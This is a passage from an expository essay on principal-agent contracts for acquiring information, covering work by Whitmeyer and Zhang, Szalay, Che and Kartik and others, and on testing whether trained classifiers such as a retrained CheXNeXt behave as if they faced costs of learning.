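Between 90 and 99 percent, the cost of learning less than doubles, but the rent grows to almost two and a half times its size. A principal who cannot collect fines therefore has reason to ask for less information than she would at the first best.

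The last column also gives the outside earnings at which the problem disappears. If the radiologist could earn 2.32λ elsewhere, the hospital would have to pay him that much anyway, and it could make that pay conditional on his being right. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that in any two-state problem, the principal reaches the first best if the agent's outside earnings are high enough relative to his cost of learning. If she can reach it for one test, she can reach it for any less informative test.

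An agent with more ways to learn is more expensive to motivate. When the careful reading was the only one available to the radiologist and cost him 3, a bonus of 7.5 was enough to get it. If he can instead choose how closely to look, at a cost of 5.65 per bit of information, the same reading still costs him 3, but the hospital must offer a bonus of 17.9 to get it. With a bonus of 7.5, he would look only closely enough to be right 72 percent of the time.

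Limited liability would matter less if the hospital could check the radiologist's findings. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite work by Rappoport and Somma in which the principal can verify the agent's posterior and pay for it directly. She then reaches the first best with a risk-neutral agent, even if she cannot fine him.

### Agents who dislike risk

When the agent dislikes risk, the principal cannot reach the first best if she wants him to learn anything. The cheapest way to pay him is a flat wage, which gives him no reason to learn. To get him to learn, she has to make his pay depend on whether he is right and compensate him for the risk.

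Whitmeyer and Zhang work through a case in which the agent values a payment of t at log(1 + t) and his cost of learning is the fall in the entropy of his belief, measured in nats. With their formulas, the contract that moves his belief from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9 pays him 0.8 for a correct call and fines him 0.8 for a wrong one. His expected pay is 0.64, whereas a principal who could watch him learn would pay a flat 0.445.

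When the prior is not 0.5, this agent also gets a rent if he can leave after learning. A contract that left him no rent would expose him to a lot of risk, so the principal saves money by leaving him a small rent and making his payments safer. The rent grows with the amount of information she asks for.

Risk aversion can also strengthen the incentive to learn. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, consider an agent who can buy one test at a fixed price and whose payments must lie between 0 and 1. In their example, the test moves his probability estimate from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75, and he earns 1 if his report is on the correct side of 0.5. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to 0.25 for the test. A moderately risk-averse agent would pay up to 0.263, because the test makes his income safer than guessing at even odds would. As risk aversion becomes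 extreme, the amount falls toward zero, because the agent cares almost only about the worst outcome and can still be wrong after the test.

Whitmeyer and Zhang's principal can vary her expected payment freely and minimizes it, while Liu and Saona fix the range of payments and look for the highest price the agent would pay for the test.

Risk aversion can also lead an agent to misreport his belief. Suppose the quadratic rule is scaled to pay at most 100 and the agent believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 for certain, which a sufficiently cautious agent prefers. Liu and Saona show how to correct the payments if the principal knows how risk-averse the agent is. A rule with a single kink at the prior still gives the strongest incentive to buy the test,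 but its payments now depend on his risk aversion. If she doesn't know how risk-averse he is, the only rules that reward learning and keep agents honest whatever their risk aversion essentially pay a fixed bonus for naming the more likely state. These rules cannot give him a strict incentive to reveal the exact probability.

### When nobody can verify the state

Unlike the hospital, many principals have to pay their experts before the truth comes out, and some never learn it. If the agent's report is the principal's only evidence, she cannot buy any information, because he will send whichever report pays most.

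Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, asks what learning a principal can induce when she must pay the agent after seeing only a noisy signal of the state. For example, a firm may hire a consultant to predict a new product's long-term profits but have to pay him when it has only early sales figures. Xia proves that if there are only two states, any informative signal is enough to induce any learning that the agent can do. The firm makes up for a weak signal by making the payments depend on it more strongly.

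Noise raises the amount the principal must pay when she cannot impose fines. Suppose the hospital must pay the radiologist before the outcome is known and compares his call with a second scan, which is right 70 percent of the time. His call matches the scan with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 if he looks and 0.5 if he guesses. To make looking worth his cost of 3, the hospital must pay 18.75 for a match, and his expected pay rises from 6.75 to 12.375. With fines, it could pay 9.375 for a match and charge 9.375 for a mismatch, and his expected pay would again be 3.

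Xia compares this scan with another that correctly classifies half of the patients in one state and 80 percent in the other. Neither scan is more informative in Blackwell's sense, but Xia shows that the 70 percent scan is always cheaper for motivating an expert. Using the other scan would raise the radiologist's expected pay to 14.375.

With three or more states, there are signals that do not let the firm induce certain kinds of learning at any price. Suppose profits can be low, medium or high, and early sales of a medium product have the same distribution as an even mixture of the other two. A consultant who is sure of "medium" then expects the same early sales as one who thinks "low" and "high" equally likely. Any given report earns both the same expected payment, so the firm cannot reward the consultant for learning which of the two beliefs is right. Xia proves that the firm can induce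 any feasible learning if no state's pattern of signals is a combination of the others' patterns. The result also assumes that the consultant can learn about the signal only by learning about the state. If he could predict early sales directly, the contract would reward him for doing that instead.

Other principals base pay on their own decisions. A firm, for example, typically pays a headhunter a fee if it hires the candidate. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that such contracts can rule out some kinds of learning, leave the agent a larger rent, and distort the principal's decision, because her choice now affects what she owes.

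Buying information is harder when the agent also acts on what he learns. A fund manager may research companies and then choose a portfolio, while his client sees only the return. A bonus for high returns rewards careful research but may also reward gambling. Liu and Saona cite work by Papireddygari and Waggoner that combines hidden learning with hidden action, in a setting where the principal sees only the final outcome and cannot fine the agent.

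### People who must learn their own preferences

A customer may not know how much she values a product until she has spent time trying it, and nobody else can check her valuation. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, ask how a company could forecast demand in this situation. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which had not yet been released.

In the classical method, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, each participant states the highest price she would pay for a product. She then buys it at a randomly drawn price if that price is no higher than her answer. Since her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays, she does best to answer honestly. But if finding out what the product is worth to her takes too much effort, she will honestly report an uninformed guess.

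Camara and colleagues add a bet on the average answer. Before the sale, each participant predicts that average, and the company pays her for accuracy using a proper scoring rule. The company can make this reward as large as it likes. Suppose everyone overrates the product for the same reason. Anyone who discovers the reason can predict the average answer more accurately, so participants will look for it if the reward is large enough. They keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated, and unrelated errors cancel out in a large sample. In favorable equilibria, the average answer approaches the true average value. In every equilibrium, the company's estimate is at least as good as one based on the participants' shared prior.

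The guarantee covers the average but not other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price. Suppose half of all customers would value the product at 10 and half at 0, with each person's value independent of everyone else's. If nobody investigates, everyone answers 5, and the average is correct. Learning their own values wouldn't help customers predict that average, so the bet gives them no reason to do so. The survey would then suggest that nobody will buy at a price of 6, although half of the customers would if they knew their values. Camara and colleagues prove that no other mechanism can give the same guarantee for such quantities.

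They apply the same idea to voting. Committee members bet on the margin of a vote before casting their ballots, which gives them a reason to study the options. Both applications assume a planner who can recruit as many people and spend as much money as he likes, so we learn little from them about what the information would cost.

### When the principal doesn't know the agent's costs

Whitmeyer and Zhang's payment formula contains the agent's cost curve, which a principal may not know. *Contracting for Information* (Wang, 2026) studies an expert who knows whether his costs are high or low and a principal who doesn't. She can see which method he uses and pay for it directly, so she only has to find out his costs.

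Suppose a correct decision is worth 10, the prior is 0.5, and a bit of information costs an efficient radiologist 4 and an inefficient one 6. Half of radiologists are efficient and half are inefficient. If the hospital reimbursed the costs radiologists reported, the efficient ones would claim to be inefficient. To prevent this, it must pay the efficient ones a rent of 2 for every bit it asks of the inefficient ones. It can reduce this rent by asking the inefficient ones for less information. Wang's formulas imply that efficient radiologists should be right 85 percent of the time, the same as at the first best, and inefficient ones 70 percent of the time, down from 76 percent at the first best.

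Wang then lets the expert make a hidden investment, such as training, before he knows his costs. Suppose training raises a radiologist's chance of becoming efficient from one half to three quarters. Training is then worth up to 0.14 to him and the hospital together. He trains only to earn the rent that efficient radiologists get, and under the contract just described he would spend at most 0.06. The hospital can raise that rent by asking inefficient radiologists for more information, but it then has to pay the higher rent to every efficient one. Raising the rent is no longer worthwhile for the hospital when training costs more than about 0.10, so it forgoes some training that is worth more than it costs.

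Wang proves that the principal never induces too much investment when there are two possible cost levels, though she sometimes does when there are three. To encourage investment, it can also be best for her to ask for more distinct posteriors than there are states, which Whitmeyer and Zhang's principal never has to do. Wang's principal can pay for the method itself, so these results give an upper limit on what she could achieve by paying according to the state.

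Whitmeyer and Zhang describe work by Carroll (2019) on a principal who has limited knowledge of how the agent can learn and judges each contract by the worst result it could produce. Giving the agent a share of her payoff has some appeal for her because, whatever methods he has, learning that raises the expected value of his share also raises the expected value of hers.

A principal who hires repeatedly can instead experiment with the payments. Liu and Saona cite a 2023 paper by Chen and coauthors in which the principal learns a good scoring rule through repeated interaction, without knowing the agent's costs or his test at the start. In the running example, a hospital that slowly raised its bonus would see the share of correct calls jump from 50 to 90 percent when the bonus reached 7.5. It would get only guesses in trials below that level and overpay in trials above it. A radiologist who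 expected to be hired again might guess on purpose for a while to make the hospital raise its offer.

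## Why might a principal give the agent an objective that differs from her own?

If the agent is risk-neutral and can bear losses, the principal can sell him the project. He will then learn and decide as she would want, and she can collect the surplus through the price, so she gains nothing by giving him a different objective.

For the agent to value information as much as the principal does, his pay has to follow her gains and losses in full, which is often impossible. A judge's salary doesn't depend on whether his verdicts were right, and a junior analyst cannot cover the losses from a bad investment. Such an agent may still want good decisions, but he weighs the effort of learning against only his own share of the benefit, so he learns too little. The principal may then gain by giving him an objective that differs from her own, if this makes him learn more and doesn't make the decisions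 too much worse.

### Banning the safe choice

*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) studies a principal and an agent who agree completely on the best decision in each state. We can illustrate its numerical example with a factory. Demand will be high with probability 3/8, steady with probability 1/4 and low with probability 3/8, and the right responses are, respectively, to expand the factory, keep it as it is and close it. The owner and her manager each lose nothing if the decision fits demand, 4 if it is one step off and 16 if it is two steps off. The manager can find out what demand will be, at a cost of c.

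If he doesn't find out, he loses 3 on average by keeping the factory as it is, so learning is worth 3 to him and 6 to the two of them together. When c is between 3 and 6, he stays ignorant, even though learning would be worth its cost to the two of them together. The owner can change this by ruling out the middle option.

| Manager's average loss, before the cost of learning | All three options | Expand or close only |
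|---|---|---|
| Without learning | 3 | 7 |
| After learning | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from learning | 3 | 6 |

The ban hurts an ignorant manager every time and an informed one only when demand is steady, so it doubles his benefit from learning. It also adds 1 to each one's average loss if he learns, because a factory with steady demand must now expand or close. Their joint loss is then 2 + c, compared with 6 if there is no ban and he doesn't learn. The ban is therefore worthwhile only if c is below 4, and if c is below 3 the manager would have learned anyway. If c is between 3 and 4, both can gain from a contract that forbids the middle option and pays the manager a fixed sum toward his effort.

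In Szalay's general model, the decision can be any number in a range, and the agent's effort raises the chance of discovering the state. The principal does best to forbid an interval of decisions centered on the one both would choose without information. She still allows the extreme decisions, because banning them would make information less useful. In one of Szalay's calculations, the forbidden interval covers only about 4.5 percent of the range when all states are equally likely, and about 17 percent when 99 percent of the probability is at the two ends.

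The ban works best on an agent who cares moderately about the decision. If the agent cares very little, the ban will barely increase effort and will mostly lead to worse decisions. An agent who cares a great deal needs no further incentive.

The owner must also keep to the ban. If the manager reports steady demand, both of them would rather leave the factory alone, and a manager who expects the owner to allow this has no extra reason to learn about demand. Szalay limits the argument to cases where the principal cannot easily go back on the rule. A judge, for example, must convict or acquit even when the evidence is unclear, and the law doesn't change from trial to trial.

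Szalay's agent doesn't respond to monetary incentives because he is infinitely averse to income risk. If the manager were risk-neutral and had enough wealth, the owner could make him bear her loss as well as his own, in return for a fixed payment. With all three options open, learning would then be worth 6 to him, so he would learn whenever c was below 6.

### Exaggerating what the agent reports

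Szalay also considers a risk-neutral agent whose pay can depend on what he reports but not on how the decision turns out. The principal no longer needs to forbid the middle action. If the agent admits that he learned nothing, she takes that action and pays him less. He would then be tempted to claim that he had found a state close to the middle, so she overreacts to such claims to make them unattractive. A report slightly above the average leads to an action well above it. The agent puts in more effort as a result, but the principal takes a somewhat wrong action after almost every successful inquiry.

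The same exaggeration appears in contracts between buyers and suppliers. In Szalay (2008), in *Contracts with endogenous information*, a seller can investigate his production costs before he accepts an order, and the buyer sees neither his effort nor what he finds. Suppose the cost per unit is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The buyer offers a choice of two contracts:

| Small order | Large order | Profit without investigating | Average profit after investigating | Gain from learning |
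|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units for 1,200 | The same | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 90 units for 1,080 | 110 units for 1,280 | 180 | 200 | 20 |
| 70 units for 840 | 130 units for 1,440 | 140 | 200 | 60 |

A seller who hasn't investigated his cost expects the same profit from either contract in the same row. A seller who has investigated takes the large order if his cost is 8 and the small one if it is 12, and in this example he gains the difference between the two quantities. The buyer can therefore increase the seller's incentive to investigate by widening the gap between the quantities, or remove it by fixing the quantity.

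Szalay finds that a buyer may want to do either, because information always benefits the seller but can help or hurt the buyer. Both changes cost her something, since they move the quantities away from those she would choose for a seller who already knew his costs. In earlier models, where the agent learned everything or nothing, the order also jumped at the expected cost. Szalay shows that the jump disappears when the seller can learn by degrees, but the exaggeration remains.

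The distortion in this model depends on the seller's right to investigate before deciding whether to sign. If he had to sign first and could bear losses, the buyer could in effect sell him the project and would need no distortion.

### Hiring someone who disagrees

A principal can also change the agent's incentives by choosing whom to hire. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), the adviser wants the same decision as the decision maker in every state, but the two have different priors and know that they disagree.

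Suppose a factory manager has to set next year's output, and both she and her adviser want it to match demand, with a loss equal to the squared error. She expects demand to be 10 and he expects 11, and each thinks demand has a variance of 1. The adviser may be able to obtain a customer survey that measures demand with an error variance of 1. After seeing the result, each would estimate demand as the average of that result and their own original expectation.

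Without a survey the manager will produce 10. The adviser expects this to cost 2, of which 1 comes from the uncertainty and 1 from what he regards as her mistaken prior. If both see a survey, the uncertainty falls to 0.5 and their preferred outputs are only 0.5 apart, so he expects a loss of 0.75. The survey is worth 1.25 to him. An adviser who agreed with the manager would gain only 0.5. In general, if D is the difference between their priors and ρ is the weight that each would put on the survey, the adviser's gain is

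(fall in variance) + D² − (1 − ρ)²D².

Che and Kartik call the last two terms the persuasion motive. The adviser and the manager each expect the evidence to bring the other's view closer to their own.

He may also hide a survey whose result hurts his case, although he cannot fake one. Suppose the manager believes that he obtains a survey half the time. In equilibrium, he hides results between about 7.7 and 9.7. When he reports nothing, she suspects a low result and produces 9.85 instead of 10. This moves output further from what he wants, which gives him another reason to look for a survey he can show her and raises his gain from finding one to at least 1.56.

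An adviser who disagrees with the manager works harder but hides some results. In this example he obtains a survey 50 percent of the time, and she does as well with him as she would with a like-minded adviser who obtained one 39 percent of the time and always showed it to her. Disagreement therefore helps her only if a like-minded adviser would obtain a survey less than 39 percent of the time. If effort were fixed, she would always do best with a like-minded adviser. Che and Kartik prove that when effort isn't fixed, at least some difference of opinion is better than none, because for small differences the benefit of the adviser's motive to persuade her outweighs the loss from hidden results.

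The result is specific to differences in belief. Suppose an adviser shares the manager's prior but wants output to be 1 higher than she does. He doesn't expect a survey to move her toward his preferred output, so a survey whose findings they both see is worth only 0.5 to him. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, a small difference in preferences makes the decision maker worse off, although a large one can make her better off.

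The manager also loses the benefit of disagreement if she lets the adviser set output himself. Without a survey, he would produce 11 and, by his own reckoning, lose only 1, so a survey would again be worth just 0.5 to him.

Che and Kartik assume that the adviser's pay cannot depend on his effort or on the information he provides, as is the case for many politicians and scientists who try to influence opinion. If the manager could make a like-minded adviser bear her losses as well as his own, his gain from a survey would double to 1 and he would have no reason to hide the result.

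### Paying two advocates

Some organizations assign people to argue for one side rather than to find the right answer. In a trial, one lawyer argues for each side, and in many governments the spending ministries argue for larger budgets while the finance ministry argues for smaller ones. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains such arrangements as a way to get people to look for information. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model.

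A decision maker can raise a budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it and, independently, evidence for cutting it. She wants to make a change if she has evidence only for that change, and to leave the budget alone if she has evidence for both or neither. She cannot base a contract on anyone's effort or evidence because neither is verifiable, so she can tie pay only to the decision. She also cannot impose fines.

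Suppose each search costs the agent 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4. If he searches for only one kind of evidence, the budget changes 40 percent of the time. If he searches for both kinds, it changes 48 percent of the time, because the evidence cancels out when both searches succeed. To make the second search worth its cost, the decision maker must pay him a bonus of 12.5 whenever the budget changes. His expected pay is then 6, although his effort costs only 2. If each search succeeded more than half the time, a second search would make a change less likely, and no such bonus would get him to do both.

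Now suppose she hires two agents and pays one only if she raises the budget and the other only if she cuts it. Each agent earns a bonus when he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't, which happens 24 percent of the time. On average, a bonus of 4.17 exactly covers the cost of his search, so she gets both searches for an expected payment of 2.

Beniers and colleagues show that advocates become more expensive when evidence can arrive at different times. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, so he will keep searching only if he is also paid when the status quo is kept. But then he can sometimes collect this payment without searching. The decision maker can reduce the excess pay by having the advocates search one after the other and setting the second one's bonus after the first has finished, but she then has to wait longer or settle for less information.

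If she could verify the evidence, she could pay a single agent 2.5 for each piece and get both searches for 2, so advocates would have no advantage in this example. But *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones even when contracts can depend on the information provided.

### Accepting worse decisions, or offering a menu

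If an expert has no stake in a decision, the principal has to give him one through a payment scheme. *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem* (Zermeño Vallés, 2012) shows that if she offers him only one scheme, she may have to accept worse decisions in order to motivate him. She can often avoid this by letting him choose from a menu of schemes after he has learned something.

One of his examples is an expert who advises a gambler on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. Suppose the teams are equally likely to win before any research, and research will move the expert's probability of a Celtics win to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9, each equally likely. The bookmaker's odds make the Celtics the better bet whenever that probability is above 0.3. The gambler can pay the expert at most $100 and cannot fine him.

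With a single scheme, the gambler can pay $100 for any winning bet. The expert then gains $26.67 on average from his research, but at a probability of 0.4 he recommends the Lakers, which is the wrong bet at these odds. To correct this, the gambler can cut the payment for a winning bet on the Lakers to $67, but the expert's average gain from research then falls to $11.11. If the research costs the expert $20, the gambler must accept the wrong bet one time in three or do without the research.

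A menu solves the problem by separating the expert's pay from the bet. The expert recommends a bet and then chooses whether to receive $100 if the Celtics win or $100 if the Lakers win. If the Celtics' probability of winning is 0.4, he tells the gambler to bet on them and chooses the payment for a Lakers win. He gains $26.67 from research, and the gambler always places the right bet.

The menu works fully because everyone learns who won, whatever the bet was. But when a firm rejects a project on an expert's advice, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, so the expert's pay cannot depend on whether he was right. Zermeño Vallés finds that even with a menu, the firm should undertake some projects that it would rather reject, because it can base the expert's pay on their results. Without menus, some distortion of the firm's decisions is almost always best, and it may even favor decisions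 that reveal less.

The expert in this model is risk-neutral, so the distortions come from limited liability. They stop being worthwhile when the losses from worse decisions exceed the value of the extra research.

### What part of a contract is a distortion

A contract can pay the agent something very different from the principal's payoff without changing what he wants to do. *Contracts for acquiring information* makes this precise by splitting the best contract into

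payment = (share of output) − (state-dependent transfer) − (distortion).

The principal can take surplus from the agent through a transfer, by leaving him a smaller share, or by distorting his objective. The transfer doesn't affect learning, just as the base payments in Whitmeyer and Zhang's contracts don't. A smaller share need not affect it either, if the agent has a limited capacity to learn and the share is still large enough to make him use all of it. Only the distortion changes how he weighs one decision against another. The principal uses it when limits on liability stop her from taking more of the surplus in the other two ways.

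In the paper's example, an investor hires an adviser to choose between two assets. The safe one always yields 5, and the risky one yields 10 if its price rises (probability 1/3) and nothing if it falls. If the adviser receives the full output but pays a transfer of 5 when the price rises, he earns 5 for a right choice and nothing for a wrong one. His reward for learning is the same as if he owned the investment, and he never has to pay a fine.

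Such a contract pays the adviser generously. If learning costs him 0.35 per bit, he will be right almost every time, and their joint gain after his costs will be about 6.35. But the investor receives only 1.67 of this on average, less than the 5 she could get by buying the safe asset herself. If she lowers the reward for a right choice to 1, the adviser is right 88 percent of the time. Their joint gain falls by about 0.41, but her share rises to 5.19.

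How the principal should distort the payments depends on how learning about one state affects the cost of learning about another. When entropy measures the cost, she should attach a reward or penalty to each decision, to discourage those likely to leave the agent at his liability limit and encourage those likely to leave her at hers.

If the adviser could pay fines, the investor would not need to distort his objective. She could pay him 0.32 for a right choice and fine him 4.68 for a wrong one. The difference is again 5, so he would learn as much as an owner would, and she would keep the whole 6.35.

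## Can a trained model be treated as an agent that chooses what to learn?

A designer choosing a loss function is like a hospital choosing a fee schedule. Both set rewards, and both might get more learning by rewarding something other than what they care about. But the theory of fee schedules assumes an agent who compares ways of learning and picks the one that suits him best. A neural network makes no such comparison during training; a program adjusts its parameters in small steps. In *Modeling Machine Learning* (2022, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025), Caplin and colleagues ask whether the results of training still look like such an agent's choices.

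Modern training systems are too complicated to analyze as a whole, even for someone who understands each part. Economists have the same difficulty with people, and their models of choice leave out neurons and eye movements. They write down a simple model, work out a condition that behavior meets if and only if the model could have produced it, and check the condition against data. If the data satisfy the condition, the person behaves "as if" the model were true.

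A classifier is in some ways easier to study with this method than a person. Researchers have to guess what a person values, but they write the classifier's loss function themselves and can change it at will. Ordinary performance data also include both the prediction and the truth for every case, which researchers can rarely get for human decisions outside the laboratory.

### A fixed menu or a cost

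Caplin and colleagues test two models in which the agent makes the best prediction it can from its posterior. The models differ in what limits the agent's information.

In feasibility-based learning (called capacity-constrained learning in the published version), the agent picks the information structure with the lowest expected loss from a menu that is the same for every loss function. This is close to the usual picture of training, in which a network does as well as its design and data allow. If that picture is right, a designer should train on exactly the objective she cares about. Caplin and colleagues compare this kind of learning to a factory moving along a fixed production frontier when prices change.

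In cost-based learning, each information structure Q also has a pseudo-cost K(Q), and the agent minimizes

(expected loss) + K(Q).

Like the menu, K cannot depend on the loss function. The feasibility-based model is the special case in which K is zero for everything on the menu and infinite for everything else. With other cost functions, the agent may pass up information that would lower its loss, so a designer can no longer assume that training on her own objective is the best way to achieve it.

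In the 2022 version by Caplin and colleagues, the cost K stood for the intrinsic difficulty of learning the truth with a given training procedure and data. The later versions claim only that the network behaves as if it had such a cost.

### Retraining an X-ray classifier

The experiment used CheXNeXt, a network with 121 layers that a medical team published in 2018 to find diseases in chest X-rays. Caplin and colleagues retrained it on the 112,120 images of ChestX-ray14 to detect pneumonia alone. If a is the network's score for an image, its loss was

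−β log a if the patient had pneumonia, and −(1 − β) log(1 − a) if not.

They set β to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, so a case of pneumonia counted about 2.3, 9 or 99 times as much as a healthy patient. An earlier version of the network used a ratio of roughly 99 to make up for the rarity of pneumonia. The rest of the procedure was the same for every weight. The training program cut its step size tenfold whenever the loss on a separate set of images stopped improving, and used that loss to decide when to stop.

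Training is partly random, so two runs with the same loss function produce somewhat different networks. To reduce this noise, Caplin and colleagues trained hundreds of networks at each weight. They scored each image by averaging the results of 96 networks that had not trained on it. The experiment took about 1,800 hours of computing on graphics processors.

### Do the scores fit what the network has learned?

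Both models require a condition that Caplin and colleagues call loss calibration. It holds if the loss never falls when all the images with a certain score get the same new score instead. If the loss does fall, the network was not making the best use of its information. The images have to change score together because the data don't show whether the network could have told them apart.

Economists developed the condition for people. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which each action must be right at least as often as it is wrong.

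For the weighted loss, the condition determines the score exactly. If a share γ of the images in a group show pneumonia, their score must be

a = βγ / (βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ)).

When β is 0.5, the score equals γ. When β is 0.99, an image with the average risk of 0.0127 must get a score of 0.56, and one with a risk of 0.10 must get 0.92. A doctor who read these scores as probabilities would think the average patient probably had pneumonia.

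For each weight, Caplin and colleagues sorted the images into ten groups by score and compared the share of pneumonia cases in each group with the value given by the formula. The two were close at every weight. In a companion paper, *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), they inverted the formula and recovered well-calibrated probabilities from the weighted scores.

The evidence for this condition is a set of graphs for averaged networks, with no formal test. Single deep networks are often overconfident, which violates the condition, and Caplin and colleagues think averaging probably explains why theirs were not. They also cite a 2021 comparison of 180 image classifiers by Minderer and coauthors, in which the most accurate recent models were better calibrated than earlier ones. If a network did violate the condition, a line of code run after training could easily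 correct it.

### Would another loss function have taught it more?

The same network design and images produced all three information structures, so all three must have been feasible in each training run. The feasibility-based model therefore makes the stronger prediction that training on any given loss function should give the lowest loss on that function.

To compare only what the networks had learned, Caplin and colleagues converted each score back into a probability and then into the best score for the loss function they were measuring. The table shows the results multiplied by 100.

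| Loss measured with | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Training at 0.7 gave the lowest loss in every row. A designer who thinks a case of pneumonia matters 99 times as much as a healthy patient would have done better to train at 0.7 and convert the scores afterward. Caplin and colleagues reject the feasibility-based model with a p-value of about 0.001, after a conservative correction for multiple comparisons. They resampled the images but not the training runs, so the p-value depends on the averaging having removed most of the randomness of training.

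The differences are small. In the last row, training at 0.7 lowers the loss by about 0.4 percent compared with training at 0.99. A fairer comparison measures improvement over a program that has learned nothing and gives every image the same score. The lowest loss such a program can reach by the 0.99 measure is about 1.54. Training at 0.99 improves on this by 0.170 and training at 0.7 by 0.175, about 3 percent more.

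### Can a cost explain the pattern?

An agent with learning costs may pass up useful information, but it has to do so consistently. Caplin and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which one set of predictions is better than another by 1 under one loss function and by 0.5 under a second. If the agent uses the worse set under the first loss function, the better set must cost at least 1 more. If it uses the better set under the second, that set can cost at most 0.5 more, so no cost is consistent with both choices.

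There are six ways to pair the three loss functions with the three sets of predictions. A pseudo-cost exists exactly when the actual pairing has the lowest total loss of the six. The actual pairing had the lowest total, so Caplin and colleagues could not reject the cost-based model.

They consider the test powerful because each of the other five pairings would have failed it. Caplin and colleagues also reported in a 2022 presentation that 83.3 percent of 100 million randomly generated datasets failed. This is the expected five in six, because only one of the six pairings can have the lowest total unless there is a tie. A network whose learning had nothing to do with costs would therefore pass about one time in six.

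The same comparisons put bounds on the pseudo-costs. The predictions from training at 0.7 are better than those from training at 0.9 by 2.548 hundred-thousandths under the 0.7 loss, so for an agent that acquired this information under that loss, the extra pseudo-cost was at most that amount. The same predictions are also better under the 0.9 loss, by 2.529 hundred-thousandths, so the extra pseudo-cost must have been at least that high for an agent that went without them under the 0.9 loss.

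| Extra pseudo-cost (hundred-thousandths) | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Training at 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 2.529 | 2.548 |
| Training at 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 4.463 | 9.938 |
| Training at 0.7 instead of 0.99 | 6.993 | 12.467 |

The bounds in the first row are so close together that, as Caplin and colleagues observe, the data almost determine the relation between these two costs. But if the lower bound had been 1 percent higher, no pseudo-cost would have fitted the data. When they resampled the images, the cost-based condition held in only 53 percent of the samples. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a cost explains the difference between training at 0.7 and at 0.9. The margins are wider for comparisons with 0.99, which provide most of the support for the model.

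In every cost function that fits, learning has a higher cost at lower values of β. Caplin and colleagues suggest that a lower β puts more weight on healthy patients, and that learning about them costs more because there are so many. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The difference may also come from the training program, which shrinks its steps and stops based on the loss, so the amount of training can change with the loss function. Caplin and colleagues propose comparing the pseudo-costs with running time, energy use and the number of epochs.

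They also connect pseudo-costs with research on implicit regularization, according to which training tends to favor simpler models, as if the loss contained an extra penalty for complexity.

### How a model differs from a hired expert

Even if a pseudo-cost describes a network's learning, much of what makes experts expensive to hire has no counterpart in training.

| | Hired expert | Model under training |
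|---|---|---|
| Outside option | Can refuse the contract or leave after learning | None |
| Limited liability | Often cannot pay fines | No limit on penalties |
| Attitude to risk | Often wants compensation for risk | Neutral, since training minimizes average loss |
| Cost of effort | Bears it himself | A pseudo-cost; the designer pays for computing |
| Payment rule | Knows it before he starts | Never sees it |
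| What the principal can check | Usually only the report and the outcome | Performance on test data |
| Uniform rise in pay | Works harder | Little or no change |

The first three rows account for most of the rents and distortions that a hospital faces. A designer does not have to leave a network any surplus, and she can use penalties that no radiologist could pay. Under cross-entropy, a score of 0.001 for a patient with pneumonia gives a loss of 6.9, ten times the loss from a score of 0.5.

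If an expert were risk-neutral and could pay fines, a hospital would do best to sell him the project, which would give him the hospital's objective. This argument counts the expert's effort as a real cost, which the hospital bears by accepting a lower price. A designer doesn't bear a network's pseudo-cost, so she would like the network to learn more than an agent would choose to learn if it had her objective and faced that cost.

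The obvious remedy is to raise the stakes. Doubling the radiologist's fee raised his accuracy from 90 percent to almost 99 percent. A designer can multiply a loss function by ten without spending more, and in the cost-based model this has the same effect as dividing every pseudo-cost by ten.

Multiplying the loss by a constant does very little in practice. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying it by ten makes every step ten times as large. The designer would then have to reduce the step size to keep training stable, which undoes the change. Autor and colleagues make this point and note that human learners are different. Caplin and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. This cancels a constant factor in the loss almost completely.

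This is a problem for pseudo-costs. Suppose multiplying the 0.9 loss by ten still produces the same network. The agent is then passing up a gain of 25.3 hundred-thousandths instead of 2.53, so the information it declines must cost at least that much more. But training at 0.7 implies that the same information costs at most 2.548 hundred-thousandths more, so no single cost function fits both results.

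Fixing the scale of each loss function in advance would avoid the contradiction, but the result of the test would then depend on the scale. Raising the 0.9 loss by 1 percent while leaving the 0.7 loss unchanged would turn the narrow pass into a narrow failure. In their experiments, Autor and colleagues scale their loss functions so that a model that reports the prior for every case has the same expected loss under each. Here, that would lower the 0.9 loss by about 17 percent relative to the 0.7 loss and widen the pass.

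The estimates are too noisy for narrowly failing the test to count as a rejection, but a pass that depends on the choice of units is weak evidence for a cost of learning. The evidence against the feasibility-based model doesn't depend on units, because it compares different networks under one loss function at a time, and multiplying that function by a positive constant doesn't change which network performs best.

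### Does training produce something that wants low loss?

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues against assuming that a network wants a low loss, or that a program trained with rewards wants reward, the way a radiologist wants his fee. The essay concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make the rewarded behavior more likely.

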